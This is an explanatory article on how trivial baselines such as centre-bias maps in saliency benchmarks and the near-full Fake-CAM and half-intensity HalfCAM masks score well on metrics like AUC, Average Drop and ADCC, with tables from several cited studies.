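People fixate the middle of a photograph more often than its edges. One reason is that photographers put the main subject there, which also raises the centre point's score in the pointing game. But the vision scientist Benjamin Tatler showed in 2007 that centrally placed features do not fully explain this tendency. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) lists other proposed causes: how an experiment frames the picture, limits on eye movement, and learned expectations about where useful information will be.

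Central gaze is therefore real behaviour that a model of where people look should predict, although a fixed centre map can predict it too.

### The controls in the MIT benchmark

The MIT Saliency Benchmark began in 2012. Its main test set, MIT300, has 300 photographs and the fixations of 39 people who looked at them freely for a few seconds. The organisers keep the fixations secret and score the maps that researchers submit. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* describes four controls:

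- The centre map is a Gaussian stretched to the proportions of the image.
- The chance map has uniform random values.
- The permutation control is a map of the fixations on another, randomly chosen image.
- The single-observer map uses one person's fixations to predict everyone else's.

The organisers estimated an upper limit by using groups of up to 19 observers to predict the fixations of equally large groups, then extrapolating the scores to infinitely many observers.

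Three of the benchmark's scores are especially common. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a fixated pixel has a higher value on the map than a pixel from anywhere in the image, with ties counting half. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the fixated pixels. The correlation coefficient (CC) compares the map with a blurred map of the fixations.

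| Map | AUC | NSS | CC | Shuffled AUC | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite observers | 0.92 | 3.29 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 2.50 |
| Single observer | 0.80 | 1.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 | −8.49 |
| Centre map | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Permutation control | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −6.90 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −1.24 |

On AUC, the centre map scores within 0.02 of a real person's fixations and covers 67% of the range from chance to the upper limit, compared with only 38% on CC and 28% on NSS. It does better on AUC because that metric depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, and hardly penalises low values in places where nobody looked. The centre map has many such values because it spreads broadly and smoothly from the middle of the image.

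### Models that rank below the centre map

The University of Tübingen took over the benchmark in 2019. Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues now host three datasets in the *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*: MIT300, CAT2000 and COCO-Freeview. For each MIT300 image, they build the centre map from the fixations on all the other images and mix in a small uniform component, instead of using a plain Gaussian as before. The new map's NSS is 1.10, compared with 0.92 for the older one, although changes to the scoring code may account for some of the difference.

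The table below combines results from the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark with those of the newest model, DeepGaze MSDB, introduced in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025). The DeepGaze models predict fixations from the internal features of neural networks trained for other visual tasks. The last row shows how well the fixations of all but one viewer predict those of the remaining viewer.

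| Map or model | AUC | NSS | Shuffled AUC | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) | 0.543 | 0.41 | 0.536 | – |
| AIM (2007) | 0.762 | 0.88 | 0.665 | – |
| Boolean map approach (2013) | 0.772 | 1.15 | 0.692 | – |
| Centre map | 0.783 | 1.10 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Graph-Based Visual Saliency (2006) | 0.806 | 1.25 | 0.630 | – |
| Judd and colleagues (2009) | 0.810 | 1.19 | 0.600 | – |
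| DeepGaze I (2014) | 0.843 | 1.72 | 0.723 | 0.48 |
| DeepGaze IIE (2021) | 0.883 | 2.53 | 0.794 | 1.07 |
| DeepGaze MSDB (2025) | 0.894 | 2.74 | 0.816 | 1.25 |
| Other viewers | 0.898 | 2.85 | – | 1.32 |

The 12 entries with a lower AUC than the centre map are all classical models, which mostly respond to simple features such as contrast and edges. They include SUN, Image Signature and RARE2012, as well as the models in the first three rows of the table. Nine of the 12 also score below the centre map on NSS. The leaderboard has two implementations of the 1998 model, with AUCs of 0.543 and 0.781. This difference is more than twice that between the centre map and DeepGaze IIE, so a low score may reflect a model's implementation as much as its theory.

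No neural network ranks below the centre map on MIT300, but several do on CAT2000, whose images range from indoor scenes to cartoons and fractals. According to the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *results CAT2000* page, the centre map has an AUC of 0.845, higher than 21 of the 29 models, including six neural networks: OpenSALICON, ML-Net, Deep Visual Attention, SalGAN, EML-NET and SALICON. On NSS, only DeepGaze IIE scores higher than the centre map, with 2.11 against 2.09.

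The centre map has an advantage over submitted models on these two datasets. It uses the fixations on the other test images, which the organisers withhold from everyone who submits a model. It therefore matches the viewing habits in the test data, which submitted models have to learn from different images.

### Shuffled AUC

Shuffled AUC removes the reward for central predictions by changing the comparison points, or negatives. Ordinary AUC compares the fixated pixels with pixels from the whole image, while shuffled AUC compares them with points that people fixated in other images. These negatives also cluster near the centre, so a centre map gives them the same values, on average, as it gives the real fixations.

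A map with only two levels shows how this works. If the marked region contains a share T of the fixations and a share F of the negatives, then

AUC = 0.5 + (T − F)/2.

In the three invented cases below, the central quarter of an image usually attracts 60% of fixations, and a region of the same size on the left usually attracts 10%.

| Marked region | Fixations inside it | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
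| Centre, ordinary image | 60% | 0.675 | 0.50 |
| Centre, slightly less central gaze | 50% | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| Left, with an interesting object there | 50% | 0.625 | 0.70 |

Under shuffled AUC, the ordinary centre map drops to exactly 0.5, which is chance. The second and third maps are equally good at marking where people looked, since each covers a quarter of the image and contains half of the fixations, but one scores below chance and the other well above it. The main objection to shuffled AUC is that it penalises a model for correctly predicting that people will look at the middle.

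The published rankings show the same effect. The model of Judd and colleagues, which has a built-in centre bias, scores 0.810 on AUC, compared with 0.762 for AIM. On shuffled AUC, AIM scores higher, with 0.665 compared with 0.600. Borji (2018) noted in *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* that the MIT benchmark ranked models by ordinary AUC and the competing SALICON benchmark by shuffled AUC, so a developer could improve a model's score on MIT by adding a centre bias and on SALICON by removing it.

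Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, proposed avoiding the conflict by treating a model as a probability distribution over fixations and deriving a separate map from it for each score. AUC amounts to guessing which of two points is a fixation and which is a negative. The best guess for the fixation is the point with the higher ratio of fixation probability to negative probability. For ordinary AUC, the negative probability is the same everywhere, so the best map is the fixation probabilities. For shuffled AUC, the best map is those probabilities divided by the probabilities of the centre map.

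In the second case in the table, the centre gets 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and the rest of the image gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The derived map therefore marks everything outside the centre and scores 0.55 instead of 0.45. The Tübingen benchmark derives maps this way for models that supply probabilities but scores ordinary maps as submitted, so the penalty still applies to most older entries.

The conversion probably also explains the centre map's unusually low shuffled AUC of 0.130 on MIT300. The centre map for each image leaves out that image's own fixations. If the benchmark divides it by a centre distribution that includes them, the result is an almost flat map with slight dips where people looked. Because AUC depends only on rank, even tiny dips can produce a very low score. On COCO-Freeview, where the centre map comes from separate training images, its shuffled AUC is 0.4999, according to the MIT/Tübingen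 Saliency Benchmark's *results COCO Freeview* page.

Shuffled AUC also depends on how the negatives are sampled. The old MIT code took negatives from ten other images and removed duplicate locations, which thins out the negatives most in the centre, where fixations overlap. The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark uses every fixation on every other image and keeps the duplicates. Jia and Bruce (2020) found that shuffled AUC still has spatial biases and proposed Farthest-Neighbor AUC, which selects a more directional set of negatives.

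### Information gain

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2015), in *Information-theoretic model comparison unifies saliency metrics*, argued for scoring models by information gain, which makes the centre map the zero point. The calculation has three steps:

1. Express the model's map and the centre map as probabilities that add up to 1 over the image.
2. At each fixated pixel, take log₂ of the model's probability minus log₂ of the centre map's probability.
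3. Average these differences over all fixations.

The result is in bits per fixation. If a model gives one fixated pixel four times the centre map's probability and another half of it, the differences are +2 and −1 bits, which average to a gain of 0.5 bits. DeepGaze IIE's gain of 1.07 bits on MIT300 means that it gives fixated pixels about 2.1 times the centre map's probability (as a geometric mean).

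Unlike shuffled AUC, information gain never ranks a model with exactly the right probabilities below the centre map. In the invented examples, if gaze within each region followed the usual pattern, such a model would gain 0.03 bits on the image with slightly less central gaze and 0.74 bits on the image with the object on the left. It would gain nothing on the ordinary image, even though it correctly predicted that people would look at the middle.

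Giving no credit for predicting central gaze can seem unfair to a model that has learned how people view pictures in general. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* points out that central gaze is part of natural viewing, and that leaving it out entirely may be a mistake when the aim is to predict that behaviour. Information gain is less open to this objection than shuffled AUC, because bits can be added. In the 2016 results, the centre map is 1.24 bits better than chance, so adding 1.24 bits to any model's gain over the centre map gives its total gain over chance.

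Information gain has a different weakness in that it severely penalises probabilities near zero, so a map of one person's fixations scored −8.49 bits in the 2016 table, far worse than chance. One person looks at only a few places, and the map is almost empty wherever other people looked. To do well, a model must spread some probability over the whole image, even if its main predictions are excellent.

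The size of the gain also depends on the quality of the centre map. A poor one raises every model's gain by the same number of bits, so the ranking of the models stays the same. The appendix to *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* compares a centred Gaussian with a centre map fitted to the fixations and finds that the Gaussian misses much of the typical pattern in many datasets. In July 2023, the benchmark's organisers corrected the information gains on CAT2000 because they had subtracted the wrong baseline score.

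A model can also rank pixels better than the centre map but assign them worse probabilities. On CAT2000, DeepGaze I has a slightly higher AUC than the centre map (0.852 against 0.845), but its information gain over the centre map is −0.15 bits.

### Different datasets have different centres

DeepGaze I's result on CAT2000 fits a wider pattern that Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge studied in 2025. They trained models on five fixation datasets and tested how well the models transferred between datasets. On average, a model trained on one dataset lost more than 40% of its information gain on another. Training on four other datasets instead of one still left 58% of that loss.

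Their remedy was to keep most of the network the same for all datasets and adjust fewer than 20 parameters for each one. These describe the centre map (the usual pattern of central gaze), its weight, which sizes of object attract attention, how strongly people prefer some things to others, and how widely fixations scatter. Adjusting them recovered 76% of the remaining loss, and about 50 images were enough for most of the benefit. Correcting the centre map and correcting the preferred sizes contributed about equally and together accounted for much of the improvement.

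The weight of the centre map needs adjusting because people make some central fixations in response to what is in the middle of the picture. The rest of the network already predicts those fixations, so a centre map at full strength would count them twice.

The effect was especially large on the CAT2000 benchmark, where a model trained on the other four datasets gained 0.20 bits over the centre map with average parameters and 0.43 bits after adjustment. The standard estimate from other viewers was 0.47 bits. On MIT300, the same adjustment raised the gain only from 1.20 to 1.24 bits.

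SALICON was the most extreme case. This dataset records mouse movements by online workers as a substitute for eye movements in a laboratory. The appendix gives three results:

| Model | Information gain on SALICON (bits) |
|---|---|
| Trained on other datasets, average parameters | −0.03 |
| Same model, parameters adjusted to SALICON | 0.26 |
| Trained on SALICON | 0.31 |

The first model was trained on five datasets of human fixations, but it did slightly worse on SALICON than the centre map, which ignores the image. Adjusting a few parameters closed 85% of the gap between it and a model trained on SALICON. It had evidently learned a good deal about what attracts attention, but its assumptions about where and how widely people look were wrong for this dataset. The comparison also favours the centre map, which already had SALICON's typical pattern built in. A model can therefore have a negative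 information gain because its general assumptions about gaze don't fit the dataset, even when it picks out the right objects.

### The centre map in the human ceiling

Predictions made from other viewers' fixations are supposed to show how well any model could do, but the newest model has passed the old estimates on two of the three benchmark datasets. On COCO-Freeview, it scored 1.07 bits above the centre map, while the predictions from other viewers scored 0.87 bits above it. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026) argue in *Raising the Ceiling* that the old estimates were too low because of the method used to turn fixations into probabilities. With only 10 or 15 viewers per image, some fixations land far from everyone else's, and the method gives them a very low probability.

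The benchmark's estimate of the human ceiling already mixed in a centre map to cover such cases. Agrawal and colleagues also added the predictions of DeepGaze MSDB, let the amount of blur vary across the image, and chose the best mixture for each picture. They tested each mixture on a viewer whose fixations it had not used. The ceiling rose from 1.32 to 1.45 bits above the centre map on MIT300, and to 1.14 on COCO-Freeview. Their table lists DeepGaze MSDB at 1.26 on MIT300. The best model now covers 87% of the distance from the centre map to the human ceiling on MIT300 and 94% on COCO-Freeview.

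Agrawal and colleagues argue that including a model in the estimate of human agreement is not circular, because the model supplies general knowledge about what people look at, while the other viewers supply what is specific to the image. Even without the model, letting the blur vary improved the estimate on every dataset, so the gain does not come only from the model.

### Always looking at the centre

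Some models predict the order of fixations as well as their positions. For these models, the equivalent of the centre map is a policy that always looks at the centre. Pan and colleagues tested this policy on Gaze-CIFAR-10, a set of small object pictures with recorded gaze, using sequences of 12 fixations. They measured dynamic time warping, a distance between two paths where lower is better. Always looking at the centre scored 702, and always looking at a corner scored 2,024. The best score for a trained model in their table was 784, which is worse than the centre policy's.

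Pan and colleagues therefore propose a score that places each result on a scale from the corner policy to a human path, subtracts the centre policy's result, averages over four metrics, and adds a small bonus for human-like movement. The best model scored 0.029, and this total is probably positive because of the bonus. The model did worse than the centre policy on path distance (836 against 702) and on NSS (0.40 against 1.15), and only slightly better on AUC (0.68 against 0.65). Pan and colleagues recommend reporting the centre and corner policies by default, and here the separate scores are more informative than the combined one.

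## Fake-CAM: an almost full mask under Average Drop and Average Increase

Class activation mapping (CAM) is one of the most widely used families of saliency methods, and researchers often compare its variants on two scores, Average Drop and Average Increase. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) tested both scores with a control they called Fake-CAM, which keeps every pixel except one in the corner. With the VGG-16 network, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15% (lower is better), compared with 26.13% for the best real method. Its Average Increase was 45.51% (higher is better), compared with 24.75% for the best real method.

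### From feature maps to a mask

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids showing where it detected certain patterns. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them, each 7 by 7. CAM gives every feature map Aₖ a weight αₖ for the class c and adds them up:

CAM(x) = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aₖ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which leaves only evidence for the class. Evaluators then enlarge the result to the size of the image.

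The variants differ mainly in how they choose the weights. The original CAM takes them from the network's final layer, which works only for certain architectures. Grad-CAM uses the average derivative of the class score with respect to each feature map, and Grad-CAM++ refines that average. *Score-CAM* (2020) multiplies the image by each feature map in turn and bases the weight on the network's resulting confidence in the class, so it needs no derivatives.

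To score a finished map, evaluators use it as a graded mask, so a pixel with a map value of 0.3 keeps 30% of its original value.

### The two scores

According to *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2024), which calls both scores conventional, Chattopadhay and colleagues proposed them in 2018. If y is the class probability on the full image and o is the class probability on the masked-in image, then

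Average Drop = the mean of 100 × max(0, y − o) / y

Average Increase = the percentage of images for which o > y.

Three invented images show how the scores work:

| Full image | Masked-in image | Drop | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 25% | no |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% | no |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0% | yes |

The Average Drop is 25% and the Average Increase is 33%. The second image lost much less probability than the first, but its drop counts twice as much because each drop is measured relative to the image's original probability. The rise on the third image does not offset the two drops. Neither formula includes the size of the mask.

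*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), a study of face-recognition models, uses the name Average Drop for the opposite test, which darkens the highlighted parts of the image and treats a large drop as good. A keep-everything mask would do very well on this version too, since darkening everything it highlights leaves a blank image.

### Fake-CAM on six networks

Fake-CAM gives each feature map a grid of weights instead of a single weight. Every weight is 1/N, where N is the number of feature maps, except the one in the top left corner, which is zero. Applied as written, these weights would average the feature maps, but Poppi and colleagues describe the result as a map that is 1 almost everywhere. They report an average map value of 100.00%, which agrees with that description and suggests that the zero covers a single image pixel. A zero in one of the 49 cells of a ResNet-50 feature map would have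 removed about 2% of the image.

Earlier comparisons had used random samples of images, which made them hard to reproduce. Poppi and colleagues used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and six networks. Score-CAM was the best real method on both scores for all six networks.

| Network | Drop, Fake-CAM | Drop, Score-CAM | Increase, Fake-CAM | Increase, Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 26.13 | 45.51 | 24.75 |
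| ResNet-18 | 0.24 | 12.81 | 45.37 | 40.41 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 8.61 | 47.54 | 46.00 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 7.20 | 43.98 | 47.93 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.34 | 7.20 | 46.70 | 45.70 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.26 | 5.37 | 42.43 | 47.70 |

Fake-CAM beats the real methods on Average Drop for every network, but its Average Increase is not always the highest, contrary to the paper's text. Score-CAM has a higher Average Increase on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101, and Grad-CAM++ is also slightly ahead of Fake-CAM on ResNeXt-101, with 42.63%. These exceptions do little to support Average Increase as a score, because even on those two networks a mask that removes one pixel came within about 5 points of the best real method.

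### What the corner pixel does

With a mask of exactly 1 everywhere, o always equals y. The mask's Average Drop is therefore 0, the best possible score, but its Average Increase is also 0, the worst possible score, because a tie doesn't count as an increase.

Changing one pixel out of 50,176 raises the network's confidence a little on some images and lowers it a little on others, which gives an Average Increase of 42% to 48%. This takes the control from the bottom of the scale to a score that most real methods in the study did not reach.

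The changes in confidence are tiny. On VGG-16, the images whose confidence did not rise lost about 0.28% of it on average, such as a fall from 0.800 to 0.798. The rates may be below 50% because some probabilities are so close to 1 that the computer stores the same number before and after the change, and these ties count as failures.

The corner pixel also prevents division by zero. Many evaluators rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 by dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest values, which is zero for a constant map. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) rescale all their maps to this range in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, and their almost full control also has one pixel set to 0.

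Fake-CAM scores poorly when the increases in confidence are measured by size instead of counted. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) re-ran Fake-CAM on four networks and proposed Average Gain, which measures how much the confidence rises. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM and Score-CAM had almost the same Average Increase, 42.6% and 41.7%, but Fake-CAM's Average Gain was 0.6% and Score-CAM's was 15.6%.

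### Map size and the ranking of real methods

Size can also affect how real methods compare. The table gives the 2021 results for VGG-16, with the average map value in the first column. Lower is better for drop and deletion, and higher is better for increase and insertion.

| Map | Average value | Drop | Increase | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 100.00 | 0.15 | 45.51 | 35.70 | 32.87 |
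| XGrad-CAM | 13.68 | 73.84 | 4.09 | 14.95 | 11.59 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.65 | 66.42 | 5.92 | 19.56 | 11.12 |
| Score-CAM | 20.27 | 26.13 | 24.75 | 47.00 | 9.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 26.33 | 32.88 | 20.10 | 36.60 | 8.82 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 28.09 | 36.72 | 16.11 | 31.36 | 10.57 |

The two methods with the smallest maps have by far the largest drops. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's maps averaged 22% and its drop was 33%, while Grad-CAM++'s maps averaged 44% and its drop was 13%. But size does not explain every difference, since Score-CAM had a lower drop on VGG-16 than two methods with larger maps. Its maps must have kept more useful parts of the image. Comparing methods at the same average map value would better show how much each one gains from choosing the right pixels.

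### Insertion and deletion without a ranking

Insertion and deletion depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels, and 50,175 of Fake-CAM's 50,176 pixels are tied for first place. The evaluator's program has to decide which of them goes first, and it could do so in several ways:

- It could go row by row from the top, so that deletion strips the image downwards and insertion fills it downwards.
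- It could choose a random order, which scatters the changes over the whole image.
- It could treat all the tied pixels as one step, which leaves only the full image and the empty one to compare. Both scores are then about halfway between the two confidences.

Fake-CAM had the worst deletion score on all six networks, between 31 and 49, while no real method scored above 21. Deletion therefore separates this control from the real methods, even though it does well on Average Drop. Insertion separates them less reliably, because Fake-CAM had the lowest insertion score on five networks but beat Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Smooth Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16.

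A map that doesn't rank pixels should score about the same on insertion and deletion if both tests use the same fill and take the pixels in random order. Removing 30% of the pixels leaves the same kind of image as adding 70%, so each curve is the other in reverse and the areas under them are equal on average. In the 2021 results, Fake-CAM's two scores are never more than 3 points apart, while Score-CAM's are 41 points apart on ResNet-50 (54.16 and 13.33).

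Zhang, Torres and colleagues got a different result in their re-run. With ResNet-50, Fake-CAM scored 50.7 on insertion and 28.1 on deletion, a gap of 22.6 points, although its map leaves almost all pixels tied. This was 44% of Grad-CAM's gap of 51.6 points. Using different fills for the two tests could produce such a gap, as could breaking ties in an order that tends to reach the object early.

The VGG-16 result also did not hold up in the re-run, where Fake-CAM had the lowest insertion score on both networks tested. Grad-CAM's insertion score on VGG-16 was 64.1 instead of 19.56, and its Average Drop was 14.2% instead of 66.42%. Differences this large probably come from how each group computed the maps, such as the layer or target class they used. Fake-CAM may therefore have beaten Grad-CAM on insertion in 2021 mostly because the Grad-CAM maps were unusually poor.

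### What an empty map would score

The keep-nothing mask does badly on both confidence scores, as it should. If the network gives the class a probability of 0.80 on the photograph and 0.001 on a blank image, the drop is 99.9%. Confidence increases only when the photograph gets an even lower probability than the blank image, so Average Increase would be close to 0. Of the two constant masks, only the full one gets an undeservedly good Average Drop.

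The result for an empty map also depends on the denominator. The formula printed in Domeniconi and colleagues' paper divides by the masked-in probability, which may be a misprint. With that denominator, the same 99.9% drop would become 79,900%.

On insertion and deletion, an empty map would get the same scores as a full one under the same tie rule, because neither ranks any pixel above another. The two also scored the same on pixel average precision in the study by Phang and colleagues. An empty map in the 2021 evaluation would probably have scored about the same as Fake-CAM, and so would also have beaten Grad-CAM on insertion with VGG-16.

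### Fake-CAM on localisation scores

Zhang, Torres and colleagues also scored Fake-CAM on seven localisation metrics, and it beat every real method on five of them. These are its results for ResNet-50 next to the best real score on each metric:

| Score | Fake-CAM | Best real method |
|---|---|---|
| Official metric (lower is better) | 63.6 | 72.2 |
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 54.0 | 64.8 |
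| F1 | 57.7 | 50.4 |
| Pointing game | 99.8 | 70.0 |
| Saliency metric (lower is better) | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| Box accuracy | 47.9 | 56.2 |
| Energy pointing game | 28.5 | 38.2 |

A pointing score of 99.8% would be expected from a rule that accepts any pixel on the object that is tied for the highest value. Fake-CAM came last on only one of the seven metrics, the energy pointing game, which penalises marking the whole image.

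The real methods might have done better on localisation error with a different threshold. Grad-CAM's error was 65.8% here and 47.5% in Fong and Vedaldi's comparison, which tuned the threshold for each method but also used a different network.

### Average Drop in recent papers

Average Drop and Average Increase are still widely used. The 2026 review by Eshghi and colleagues lists them among the standard measures for CAM-style methods. Its evaluation criteria include a check that maps change when the network's weights or labels are randomised, but no comparison with a trivial map.

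Several recent papers report Average Drop alongside other scores. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports it with Average Increase, insertion and deletion. *JAFAR* (2025) reports it with Average Gain and the composite score that Poppi and colleagues proposed as a remedy, which also accounts for the map's size and stability.

*Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection* (2026) uses Average Drop to check a selection of feature maps. The selection is considered supported if a saliency map built from those feature maps has a lower drop than the full Grad-CAM map. Fake-CAM would easily pass this check, since its drop was far below Grad-CAM's on all six networks tested in 2021. A lower drop could therefore mean only that the new map is larger or brighter.

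The most recent example is ADAPT-CAM, which Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. It calculates the settings of its weighting formula separately for each image. On 500 ImageNet images with the DenseNet-121 network, it had a large lead on the two confidence scores and almost none on the other two:

| Score | ADAPT-CAM | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Average Drop | 16.8% | 38.9% |
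| Average Increase | 34.6% | 18.6% |
| Insertion | 0.582 | 0.578 |
| Deletion | 0.089 | 0.092 |

The leads on insertion and deletion are smaller than the standard errors. Maps that were larger than the older ones but ranked the pixels about as well would produce this pattern, because insertion and deletion depend only on the ranking. Sahar and colleagues describe their maps as compact, which counts against this explanation. But their tables include neither a trivial map nor the average map value, so map size remains a possible cause.

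The same paper gives an example of a map that ignores the class but gets a good Average Drop. On photographs of flowers with ResNet-50, Eigen-CAM, which finds the dominant pattern in the feature maps, had the best Average Drop of the older methods, 31.3%. Sahar and colleagues explain that it marks the main flower, which keeps enough evidence for the classifier. But it had the lowest Average Increase, 3.8%.

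Domeniconi and colleagues included trivial maps in their tests, scoring an almost full map and a map of random values, among others, on 1,000 ImageNet images with four networks. They also tested the metrics on images where they could be fairly sure of the right explanation. They placed coloured shapes on busy pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trained networks to name the shape. The networks were correct about 99% of the time, and since every class had the same backgrounds, they must have been using the shapes.

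They then checked which metrics gave better scores to the maps that matched the shapes more closely. Average Drop had the weakest correlation of the metrics they tested, and it also came last on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts. The shapes test put Average Drop at a particular disadvantage because some shapes are very small. A map that spreads over the background is then wrong almost everywhere, but its Average Drop score does not get worse.

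### Methods that optimise confidence

Score-CAM chooses its weights by multiplying the image by a map and measuring the class confidence that remains, much as Average Drop does. This similarity probably gives Score-CAM an advantage in the comparison, although it also did well on the insertion metric in 2021.

*Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) describes SyCAM, a program that tries out formulas for the feature-map weights and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen metric. In one test, SyCAM searched for six hours for the formula with the lowest Average Drop, using 2,510 photographs and a VGG-16 network. The best formula it found adds Score-CAM's weights to those of Ablation-CAM, which measure how much the class score falls when a feature map is set to zero. Its Average Drop was 15.6%, compared with 16.2% for Score-CAM and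 30.4% for Grad-CAM.

SyCAM could not have found Fake-CAM, because its formulas give each feature map a single weight, while Fake-CAM needs a separate weight for each position. The metric does not exclude Fake-CAM, so if SyCAM could assign weights by position, an almost full mask would very likely score better than every formula in the published results.

*Opti-CAM* optimises the weights separately for each image to maximise the class score of the masked image. On ResNet-50, it reached an Average Drop of 1.5% and an Average Increase of 92.8%, compared with Score-CAM's 8.6% and 56.7%. Its insertion and deletion scores on that network were the worst of the real methods. On VGG-16, it had the second-lowest insertion score but the second-best deletion score. *OptiCAM* (2023), a set of slides on the method, notes that its maps are more spread out.

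Mask size alone can't explain Opti-CAM's results. In the same test, an almost full mask raised the network's confidence on only 46.0% of the images, and its Average Gain was 1.6%, compared with 68.8% for Opti-CAM. Opti-CAM does find masks that make the network much more confident, but this doesn't establish whether those masks show why the network was confident in the original photograph.

Zhang, Torres and colleagues tested VGG-16 with two masks, one keeping only the annotated object box and the other keeping everything else. The Average Drop was 67.2% with only the object and 44.0% with only the background. They take this as a sign that the network relies on context as well as the object. The comparison is somewhat biased against the object, since a small rectangle surrounded by black may differ more from the network's training images than a photograph with a rectangle missing.

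They also removed the object box from each method's map and scored what was left. What was left of Opti-CAM's map still raised the confidence on 47.1% of the images, while the best of the other real methods reached 42.5% with its complete map. The background may contain very strong evidence for the class. But the search may also have found patterns of light and dark that raise the class score by themselves, much as Gupta and colleagues found a mask that made a network classify a photograph of a bird as a frog. Running the same search for a class that is not in the photograph would show how much confidence the optimisation can produce without real evidence.

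## A half-intensity map under composite scores

Fake-CAM, which keeps all but one pixel of an image, gets an almost perfect Average Drop because that score ignores the size of the map. Poppi and colleagues therefore proposed a composite score, ADCC, which also depends on the map's size and stability. Fake-CAM scores 0.01% on ADCC, while most real methods score between 70% and 80%. In 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues showed that a map that dims the whole image by half gets an ADCC similar to that of real methods. When they replaced Average Drop in the composite with a test of how the map ranks the pixels, the dimming map scored badly. They did not try a centre map, which, unlike the dimming map, ranks the pixels.

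### Three parts and a harmonic mean

ADCC combines three measurements:

- Average Drop is the share of the class probability that is lost on the masked-in image.
- Coherency compares the map with a second map, which the same method makes for the masked-in image. It is the correlation between the two, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Complexity is the average value of the map, from 0 for an empty map to 1 for a full one.

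The composite is their harmonic mean, with complexity and drop subtracted from 1 so that higher is better:

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)).

The harmonic mean of three positive numbers is always less than three times the smallest, so two high scores can't make up for a very low one. The table compares the harmonic mean with an ordinary average. The first and last rows use the 2021 results, and the second row assumes that the classifier loses 99.9% of its confidence.

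| Map | Coherency | 1 − complexity | 1 − drop | Ordinary average | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM, VGG-16 | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.9985 | 0.67 | 0.00006 |
| Almost empty map | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| Score-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Fake-CAM fails on complexity and the almost empty map fails on confidence. Fake-CAM's 0.00006 is 0.006%, which rounds to the published 0.01%.

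Coherency does nothing to exclude either map. Poppi and colleagues note that it is highest when a method's output does not change with the input, and the easiest way to achieve this is to ignore the input. Every fixed map therefore gets a perfect coherency, provided that at least one pixel differs from the rest. (An exactly constant map has no standard deviation, so its correlation is undefined.)

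Actual saliency methods got similar ADCC scores in 2021. Of 25 results on six networks, 21 were between 70% and 80%, partly because larger maps tend to lose less confidence, which offsets their higher complexity. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM had a complexity of 25.6% and a confidence drop of 28.1%, while Score-CAM had 46.9% and 7.2%. Their ADCC scores were 76.1% and 75.4%.

*Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) used ADCC to compare methods, arguing that Average Drop, Average Increase, insertion and deletion are easy to manipulate. The Fake-CAM results don't support this claim for deletion, since Fake-CAM had the worst deletion score on every network.

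### Dimming the whole image

Domeniconi and colleagues define a map called HalfCAM, which sets every pixel to 0.5 except for one at 0 and another at 1. The masked-in image is the original photograph at about half intensity, with every object and edge still in place.

The two odd pixels, one at 0 and one at 1, make the map span the full range from 0 to 1, so the usual rescaling to that range leaves it unchanged. Without the pixel at 1, rescaling would raise the rest of the map from 0.5 to 1 and produce Fake-CAM. Without the pixel at 0, it would lower the rest to 0 and leave an almost empty map.

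HalfCAM has a coherency of 1 and a complexity of 0.5. If dimming the image costs the classifier 20% of its confidence, which is an assumption for the sake of the example, then

ADCC = 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.25) = 0.71.

This would be within the usual range for real methods in 2021. With no drop in confidence, HalfCAM would score 0.75, higher than 10 of the 25 published results. Even with a 61% drop, it would score higher than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 (0.535).

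Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images with four networks: ResNet-18, VGG-11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny. They report that its Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods such as Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, which weights each position in a feature map separately.

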